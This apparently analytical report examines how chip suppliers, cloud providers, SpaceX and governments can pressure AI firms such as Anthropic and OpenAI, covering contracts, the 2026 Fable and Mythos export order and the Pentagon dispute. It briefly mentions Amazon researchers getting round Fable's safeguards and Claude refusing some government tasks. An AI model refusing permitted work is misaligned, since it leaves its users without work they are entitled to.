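Anthropic depends most on chips designed by Google. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the deals named in the prospectus to between $782 billion and $807 billion, a total that mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. About half is for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs with help from the American chip company Broadcom. Anthropic rents some TPUs through Google's cloud and leases others through an arrangement with Broadcom.

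CNA reports that neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. Anthropic must therefore keep paying even if it finds cheaper chips, and Broadcom cannot lawfully take the equipment back just because it dislikes a new model. Broadcom had more leverage before it signed, and it will have some again when Anthropic needs the next generation of chips.

### Cloud providers that are also rivals

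Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft also limit what these suppliers can do. Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum sum with each and must pay the difference if it uses less. It can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. A supplier that switched off Anthropic's machines to win a veto would probably commit such a breach, and Anthropic could then stop paying. Amazon would risk losing at least $110 billion in sales.

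The figure for Google is at least $114.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Google's backlog of cloud orders in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so losing Anthropic would hurt Google but not ruin it.

A provider can still put pressure on an AI firm without breaking its contract by offering spare machines to someone else, raising the price when the contract ends, or delivering as late as the terms allow. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. A general shortage could also explain this, so the report is only weak evidence that they were holding capacity back.

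Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. They handled 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters, and kept about 16 cents of every dollar. At the end of 2025, cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the money Anthropic's customers owed it. In the first half of 2026, 48% of revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Without Microsoft, the share may have fallen slightly from 2025.

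Amazon could harm Anthropic without cutting its computing capacity, by listing Claude below Amazon's own models or making it more expensive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that providers might favour their own products in price, placement and access to computing capacity. It adds that providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate compute. Customers could still buy directly from Anthropic, but the provider would then lose its fee.

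Anthropic has responded with a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which other companies find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. The plan reduces Anthropic's need for cloud providers that compete with it, but the company still needs chips that TSMC makes.

### A landlord that can leave

SpaceX is much freer to withdraw than the other large suppliers. Since May 2026 it has rented computers to Anthropic in its Colossus data centres in Memphis, and it owns Elon Musk's AI business, which makes a competing model, Grok.

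According to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*.

Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged their deal. According to Anthropic's prospectus, it would pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Under the terms in the prospectus, neither company can cancel during the contracts' initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that if SpaceX gave notice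 the day each period ended, the contracts would finish in about late April and late June.

Much of Anthropic's compute depends on its arrangement with SpaceX, which costs $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year, so SpaceX would account for more than a third. On that estimate, SpaceX is Anthropic's largest compute supplier by yearly cost, and it is also the large supplier that can most easily withdraw.

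SpaceX would also lose a great deal. One customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computers to Anthropic and Google. Udinmwen also reports that Musk has warned his engineers that he will fire anyone who wastes processors.

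SpaceX might be able to replace Anthropic as a customer, since Google already rents from SpaceX and SpaceX could use the machines for Grok. In November 2026 an unconfirmed note on social media claimed that Anthropic's contract would end by the middle of 2027. Infobae reports that Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. His willingness would help him bargain for higher rent or better terms. However, Anthropic can use the same clause and could threaten to leave once Amazon or Google had spare machines.

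### Electricity

A large data centre may need hundreds of megawatts, and usually only one grid company can connect it. An AI firm can look for another site, or a developer can generate electricity on site with gas turbines, so a refusal in one place is more likely to delay a project and raise its cost than to end it. Construction can be fast. SpaceX's Colossus 1 was built in 122 days, according to Barchart.

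Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a firm has under contract from capacity that is powered, permitted and running. Having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller firm has, but a cloud provider cannot rent out a data centre that has no electricity yet.

Regulation limits a power company's freedom to refuse service. The cloud provider or data center developer often buys the power, so the power company may have no contract with the AI firm.

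Demands on AI firms over electricity have mainly been about cost. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to IBTimes UK. It also promised to bring new power generation online and use less power at times of peak demand. It was still working out what to do about capacity it leased in existing data centres. These promises protect other electricity customers but do not limit what Anthropic can use the power to train.

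### How fast a cut-off would bite

How much a chip cutoff affects an AI firm depends on the firm's plans. Suppose every supplier stops selling chips to two firms that each own 100 units of computing power and lose 15 a year to failure. One had planned to double its computing power next year, and the other had planned to stay the same size.

| | Firm planning to double | Firm content with its size |
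|---|---|---|
| Units now | 100 | 100 |
| Units left after a year | 85 | 85 |
| Units it wanted | 200 | 100 |
| Share of what it wanted | 42.5% | 85% |

Refusing to sell chips is a strong threat against a firm in a race but a much weaker one against a firm that has stopped growing. Without new chips, the first firm has less than half the chips it planned for, while the second can probably cope. If 15% of its remaining chips fail each year, the second firm's fleet will take more than four years to fall by half.

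Taking back rented machines works faster. If the firm rents 35 of its 100 units from a company that can end the lease on 90 days' notice, the firm could be down to 65 within three months. It might rent replacements, but short-term compute usually costs more, according to Tom's Hardware. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Anthropic could therefore afford to outbid some other tenants, though money would help less if no machines were free.

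A firm could also protect its income by cutting research first. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Suppose a firm has 100 units of computing capacity and uses 27 for customers and 73 for research and other uses. After a year without new chips, it has 85 units. If its customers need twice as much as before, it can still serve them all with 54 units, but the 31 left for research and other uses are less than half of what it had before.

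Firms already switch machines between training models and answering users' requests. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a million Amazon chips that mostly answered users' requests. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused the training during the day.

A shortage would delay the next, more capable model before affecting existing customers. An outsider worried about that model might welcome the delay, but the shortage would do little about a dangerous model already in use.

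### Why suppliers rarely refuse together

A single cloud provider's refusal matters less if the others can replace it. Suppose three providers each earn 10 a year from an AI firm. They agree to stop serving the firm until it gives them a joint veto, which each of them values at 4 a year. If all three keep to the agreement and the firm gives in quickly, each goes back to earning 10 a year and also has the veto, for a total of 14 a year.

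One provider could instead break the agreement and take all the firm's business, earning 30. It would prefer to hold out only if it valued the veto at more than 20. Each provider knows the others face the same temptation, so each has reason to doubt that the agreement will last.

If a shortage leaves no provider with a spare machine, one that breaks the agreement can only keep its original 10, which is less than the 14 it could get by holding out. A refusal by one provider is also more effective in a shortage, because the firm cannot replace the lost capacity elsewhere. Suppliers therefore have their best chance to demand control when compute is scarce, though this is also when they can charge the most for it.

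So far, scarcity has led rivals to do business with each other. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but three months later he was renting computers to the company. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) points out that the deal turned unused machines into revenue shortly before SpaceX went public, and helped a competitor of his rival Sam Altman. Since Musk supplied Anthropic despite such strong public objections, a boycott by companies with milder ones looks unlikely.

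Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors to boycott a customer. Such an agreement may be illegal even if it is meant to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to accept the alleged dangers of competition itself as a defence. Cloud providers who agreed to withhold computing capacity until an AI firm accepted safety conditions might face a similar difficulty.

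A provider can legally decide on its own not to serve a firm, although a dominant company has less freedom to do so. A government could require all providers to refuse, which would deal with the temptation to supply the firm while others refuse, and with much of the legal risk. Without such an order, a supplier that wants to hold back a dangerous model has to act alone and accept that its competitors may profit.

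Suppliers have also built a great deal specifically for these customers. Amazon created its Rainier data-centre campus for Anthropic's models, according to Mint. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have to find other users for an enormous number of its own chips, which many companies have never used. Amazon therefore has an interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer.

### What suppliers would lose if a firm failed

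Many suppliers have lent to AI firms or bought their shares, so they would lose money as well as a customer if one of those firms failed. According to Mint, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, can invest another $20 billion, and has also offered up to $15 billion in financing. Amazon and Google both own large non-voting stakes in Anthropic.

Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic is less visible. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of what is still owed.

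Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion. Broadcom's guarantee would cover up to $29 billion, or 72.5% of the debt. The sale proceeds would count toward that amount, so Broadcom would owe $14 billion and the lenders could still lose the remaining $11 billion. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion.

The equipment might not resell well. An analyst at the credit-rating agency KBRA says TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's processors, because fewer companies use them. Nvidia also supports financing for some of its large customers, and in 2025 it reportedly discussed guaranteeing loans for OpenAI's data centres. Such a guarantee helps Nvidia win an order but exposes it to losses if the customer runs out of money.

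These ties make a threat to ruin the firm less believable. If Broadcom withheld chips until Anthropic could not pay its debts, Broadcom might have to pay some of them itself. It could still threaten something smaller, such as sending the next batch of chips to another customer, because that would delay Anthropic without making it default.

Because of these ties, trouble at one firm could also spread to many others. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the wider financial system. A supplier deciding whether to refuse to supply a firm would have to consider the possible effects on its other customers and its own share price. Governments might worry about the same losses and discourage suppliers from cutting a firm off.

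### What suppliers have asked for

Cloud companies have used their position to win favorable terms. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained claims on equity and revenue, some exclusive rights, some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The AI firms had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

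The staff worried that these terms could harm competition by making it harder for AI firms to switch providers and for other developers to find computing power and skilled engineers. Some of the rights went beyond receiving information to consultation or more, but a right to be consulted about business decisions is different from a right to stop a dangerous model.

Amazon releases its $15 billion of financing for Anthropic $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Amazon's influence over Anthropic's decisions otherwise looks modest for such a large investor. It has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings, according to Mint.

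Broadcom's terms also reward growth. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. The usual interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price, UA.News reports. Delaying a profitable model for safety reasons could therefore make a firm's debt more expensive.

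Amazon and Broadcom had the leverage to set conditions, and the ones they set encourage Anthropic to use more computers and sell more AI, which is a strong sign that these suppliers want it to do so.

Musk has come closest to asking for a say over how an AI firm behaves. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) describes an alleged clause that lets SpaceX take its computers back if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". The passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison quoted mentions only the 90 days' notice.

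If the clause exists, it would matter most during the initial periods, when neither company can otherwise cancel. After March 2027 SpaceX can give notice without a reason, so it will hardly need to prove that Claude has harmed anyone. A threat to cancel could still make Anthropic more careful. But Musk sells a competing model and has accused Claude of political bias, so he might define harm to suit his business or opinions.

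Even then, he would have no right to inspect a model before Anthropic released it or to forbid a training run. He could only take SpaceX's computers away, and Anthropic could carry on with the same model on machines from Amazon or Google.

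## What governments have demanded in return for permission and contracts

A government can order a firm to stop offering a model on anyone's computers, whereas Musk could only take back his own. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, while the two were already in court over military contracts. In October 2025, two US states had attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring.

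Investors and suppliers have mostly wanted money. Governments have sometimes wanted money too, but have also asked for obedience, information and, in one case, a committee that can stop a model's release.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable was a restricted version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic had added safeguards to stop people using Fable for cyberattacks.

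Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of these safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading firm's models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

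Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, with no explanation of the threat. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everybody.

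The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and did not mention American users. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the legal power as the Export Administration Regulations. Officials treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if the foreigner is in California, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The firm had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

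Anthropic had poor alternatives. It could have sued, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", because the rules weren't designed for models that people use over the internet. But a lawsuit would take time, and ignoring the order risked criminal penalties. Anthropic had also filed for its stock market listing, and competitors could use any delay to win customers. The order hurt its business but did not close it, because Anthropic could still sell its older models.

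Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow, that other companies' models could do the same things, and that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around. It said new releases would almost stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who also thought the response was disproportionate. But a person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

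Officials and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said the firm quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to.

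| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the flaw |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff hold talks in Washington, which end without a deal |
| 26 June | Anthropic says the government will let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 |
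| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Anthropic says it will start restoring access the next day |

Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in Mythos and Fable and deal with them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The firm would also work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for those and future models, and tell it about any malicious activity.

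For 18 days, the government held a veto over who could use two of Anthropic's models. It had less control afterwards. Reports of malicious activity count as information, the lowest level on the scale of shared control. Working together on future releases seems to be consultation, since Lutnick's letter withdrew the licence requirement and the quoted terms do not oblige Anthropic to wait for approval.

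The government may have kept more control in practice than the letter suggests. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". If a firm believes officials will shut down an unapproved model, it has to treat their objections as a veto, whatever its written agreement says.

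Soon after the government shut down another firm's best models, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government choosing the customers. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but Emerson's account of power would predict that, after such a shutdown, a government can get much of what it wants from other firms just by asking.

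Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, yet a phone call to officials from its chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped take Anthropic's most powerful models off the market. Amazon stood to lose money from this, and Jassy may not have expected officials to order it. But now that officials have shown they will act on such a call, a less scrupulous competitor could exaggerate a flaw in a rival's model to delay its release.

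### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the side trying to impose limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without human control.

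Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or switch it off once the military had installed it. These facts, and much of what is known about the dispute, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin.

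In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on unsupervised killing and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people from them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

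The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in military operations. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic suggested that the military call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Having to call a company for permission is a real problem for a commander in wartime. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its two limits.

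On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without limits. Lin observed that the threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the other that it was essential. Hegseth added that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

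After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months. Hegseth forbade anyone who did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his employees that the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

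Losing the $200 million agreement would hardly have hurt Anthropic, since if spread evenly it would have brought in at most $50 million in six months, or about 0.3% of the firm's revenue in the first half of 2026. Hegseth's order was much more dangerous because thousands of companies do some business with the military. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars in total in 2026. The government used its position as a customer of other companies to threaten Anthropic's business with them, much as Farrell and Newman describe states using a hub to cut others off.

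Two laws let the government exclude risky suppliers, and Hegseth used both. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which disagreed.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
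| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | What the supplier can do to the system, whatever its motives |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's opinions? | Yes | No |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, while Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had broken its own procedures. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the firm might put something harmful into a future version. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but ruled that it could not order every military contractor to boycott Anthropic. Her decision also blocked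 Trump's order to the agencies that had acted on it.

The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

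The same two judges formed the majority in September. They pointed out that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory change it through updates, and that Claude had refused some government tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model with too many constraints might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, Military Times reported. Lin had examined one case of refusals, at a public health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had fixed the problem.

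The ruling could affect every company that restricts what the government does with its products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose terms obstruct the government. An AI firm that wants military contracts therefore has a strong reason to drop any limit the Pentagon dislikes before being asked.

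On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former national security officials, including a former head of the CIA, supported the request, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

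So Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon avoided them by buying from OpenAI. With that alternative, the Pentagon had little reason to give way, and neither did Anthropic, which had plenty of other customers, especially after Lin blocked the wider boycott in March. But the government's alternatives were not perfect. While it was defending the designation in court, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

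Hegseth wanted to remove Anthropic's limits on two uses of its models. He did not seek any say over how the company trained or tested them. This supports the view that governments will use their leverage to get obedience. It also complicates the hope for shared control, because in this dispute the AI firm was the outsider placing limits on someone more powerful.

### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

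The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained more lasting rights than the federal government did. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise how charities use their assets. It is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states could have gone to court to stop its October 2025 restructuring.

SoftBank's end-of-year deadline made a lawsuit from either state very expensive for OpenAI, even if it expected to win, so the company could not easily have waited for a court ruling. The deadline also strengthened the bargaining position of two officials whose aims were quite different from SoftBank's.

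Delaware published its terms in a *Statement of No Objection*, and California put similar ones in a *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI. Besides preserving the nonprofit's power over the company's board, they set these terms:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
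- The head of that committee may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On the scale, the committee has a veto over releases, while the attorneys general have only a right to information. This is the clearest case of an outsider using a firm's dependence to secure a check on dangerous models. Neither state got any money for itself, which counts against the idea that outsiders care only for money and obedience. California did, however, get OpenAI to promise to stay in the state, which had more to do with jobs than with safety.

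The attorneys general may have gained less than it appears. In 2024, OpenAI had already given its safety committee the power to delay releases, so they were partly protecting an existing arrangement from the company itself. The committee's members also belong to a nonprofit whose board overlaps heavily with the company's. Two independent directors may have little influence if the other directors have spent months planning a product launch.

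The states also had leverage over OpenAI because it happened to have been founded as a charity. Anthropic and Google have never been charities, so no attorney general could demand the same of them on the same grounds.

### When the state takes money or shares

The US government has also used some of its leverage over companies that supply the AI industry to raise money. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip, which was designed to comply with earlier export rules, to China without a licence. In August the government agreed to grant licences if Nvidia paid it 15% of the revenue from those sales. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%.

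Lutnick later used the same power against Anthropic. Nvidia could have refused, but it would have given up most of its Chinese business, and 85% of the revenue from those chips was better than nothing. In return, the government got a right to part of that revenue but no say in what Nvidia designed or whom else it supplied.

Charging for permission gives the government a financial reason to grant it, even though the payment does not reduce any danger the chips pose to national security. At 15%, letting Nvidia sell $10 billion of chips raises $1.5 billion for the Treasury. The legal basis for the payments was also weak, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licences. When Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, he asked for 25%. The government then imposed this as a tariff on chips that passed through the United States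 on their way to China.

The US government had promised Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, billions of dollars in grants to build factories and produce secure chips for the military. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of grants that it had not yet paid into a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel needed the money, and Trump had demanded its chief executive's resignation two weeks earlier, so it was in no position to insist on receiving the grants without giving up shares.

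The US government took no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote its shares as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. Its position is therefore much like Amazon's as an investor in Anthropic. The closest thing it has to a control right is an option to buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its factory business, which makes selling that majority less attractive.

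Two months before the Intel deal, the U.S. government demanded vetoes in return for letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. It received a "golden share", a single share whose holder can block U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants. Trump or someone he chooses holds these vetoes while he is president, and government departments hold them afterwards.

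An AI firm could give a government a golden share with a veto over model releases, and the U.S. Steel case shows that this is practical. Trump demanded vetoes at U.S. Steel to protect factories and jobs that voters could see, but at Nvidia and Intel he was content with money. A government that sees an AI firm mainly as a source of growth may also ask for a percentage rather than a veto.

### Electricity and a voluntary accord

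States can also make demands in return for access to the electricity grid. A 2025 Texas law applies to new users that need 75 megawatts or more. They must pay for a study of their connection, disclose whether they have applied for the same power elsewhere in the state, and let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency before homes lose theirs. Developers can build in other states instead, which limits how much Texas can demand.

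The law gives the grid operator a limited power to halt a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI, and it would apply equally to a steelworks.

The firms made their broadest set of promises in a White House accord on advanced AI. Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

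If the firms carry out the accord, it would rank as outside audit on the scale, so they gave up little. It is hard to identify anything specific that the government threatened to withhold in return. But Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from military work, and every signatory had seen the government take down two models in a day. The firms may have signed hoping to avoid stronger rules, or to stay on good terms with an administration that could hurt them.

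### What other governments could ask

The Netherlands and Taiwan have authority over ASML and TSMC, the narrowest chokepoints in chip production. Governments can attach conditions to export licences, so either could in theory demand something of an American AI firm by delaying the machines or chips it relies on, though neither has done so.

In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the right to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because he feared that it would move its technology out of Europe. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended his order in November. He had legal power and physical control of the headquarters, but he could not replace the stage of production that China controlled.

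In September 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa, which had been trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, but suspended the restrictions two days later. Taiwan would have much more to lose in a quarrel with the United States, on which it relies for weapons. The US government could retaliate against Taiwan or the Netherlands far more severely than American AI firms could.

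Gulf states have money that AI firms want. An Abu Dhabi investment company has put money into OpenAI, and the United Arab Emirates has obtained a large data centre in which OpenAI is a partner. In a July 2025 message to employees, which Wired obtained, Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek Gulf money after all. He conceded that the prospect of further investment could give the funders some soft power over the firm. So far, the Gulf states have visibly sought access to chips, returns and a domestic AI industry. None of these is a check on how a firm builds its models, and many people would object if an unelected monarchy asked for one.

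Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about the most capable models, test them, and order a firm to restrict a model or withdraw it from a market of about 450 million people. It can also fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A firm can instead release its model everywhere else first, which loses it European customers but lets it keep operating.

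Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI could have managed without Italy, but other European regulators were watching, and losing the rest of Europe would have been harder.

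### Whether this shares power or moves it

A government that wins a concession from an AI firm may only be moving power from one small group to another. Sastry and colleagues listed this risk when they proposed controlling AI through compute. The American cases provide some evidence for it, because a few people in the executive branch made most of the decisions.

| Episode | Who made the demand | Who else could stop it | What it added to shared control |
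|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | Commerce Department | Courts, though Anthropic negotiated instead | A veto for 18 days, then information and consultation |
| Pentagon dispute | The president and the secretary of war | Two courts, which disagreed | Nothing |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Two state attorneys general | Courts, and OpenAI by dropping its plan | A committee's veto over releases |
| White House accord | The president | Each firm, by ignoring it | Outside audit, if firms carry it out |

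In June the Commerce Department took two products off sale worldwide in one evening, with a letter that gave no details of the danger. Lin found that officials in the Pentagon dispute had punished a company for its opinions. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic claims that the September ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic was arguing its own case, but a president who can frighten every AI firm into dropping its limits on surveillance would be more dangerous than one who has to argue with the firms.

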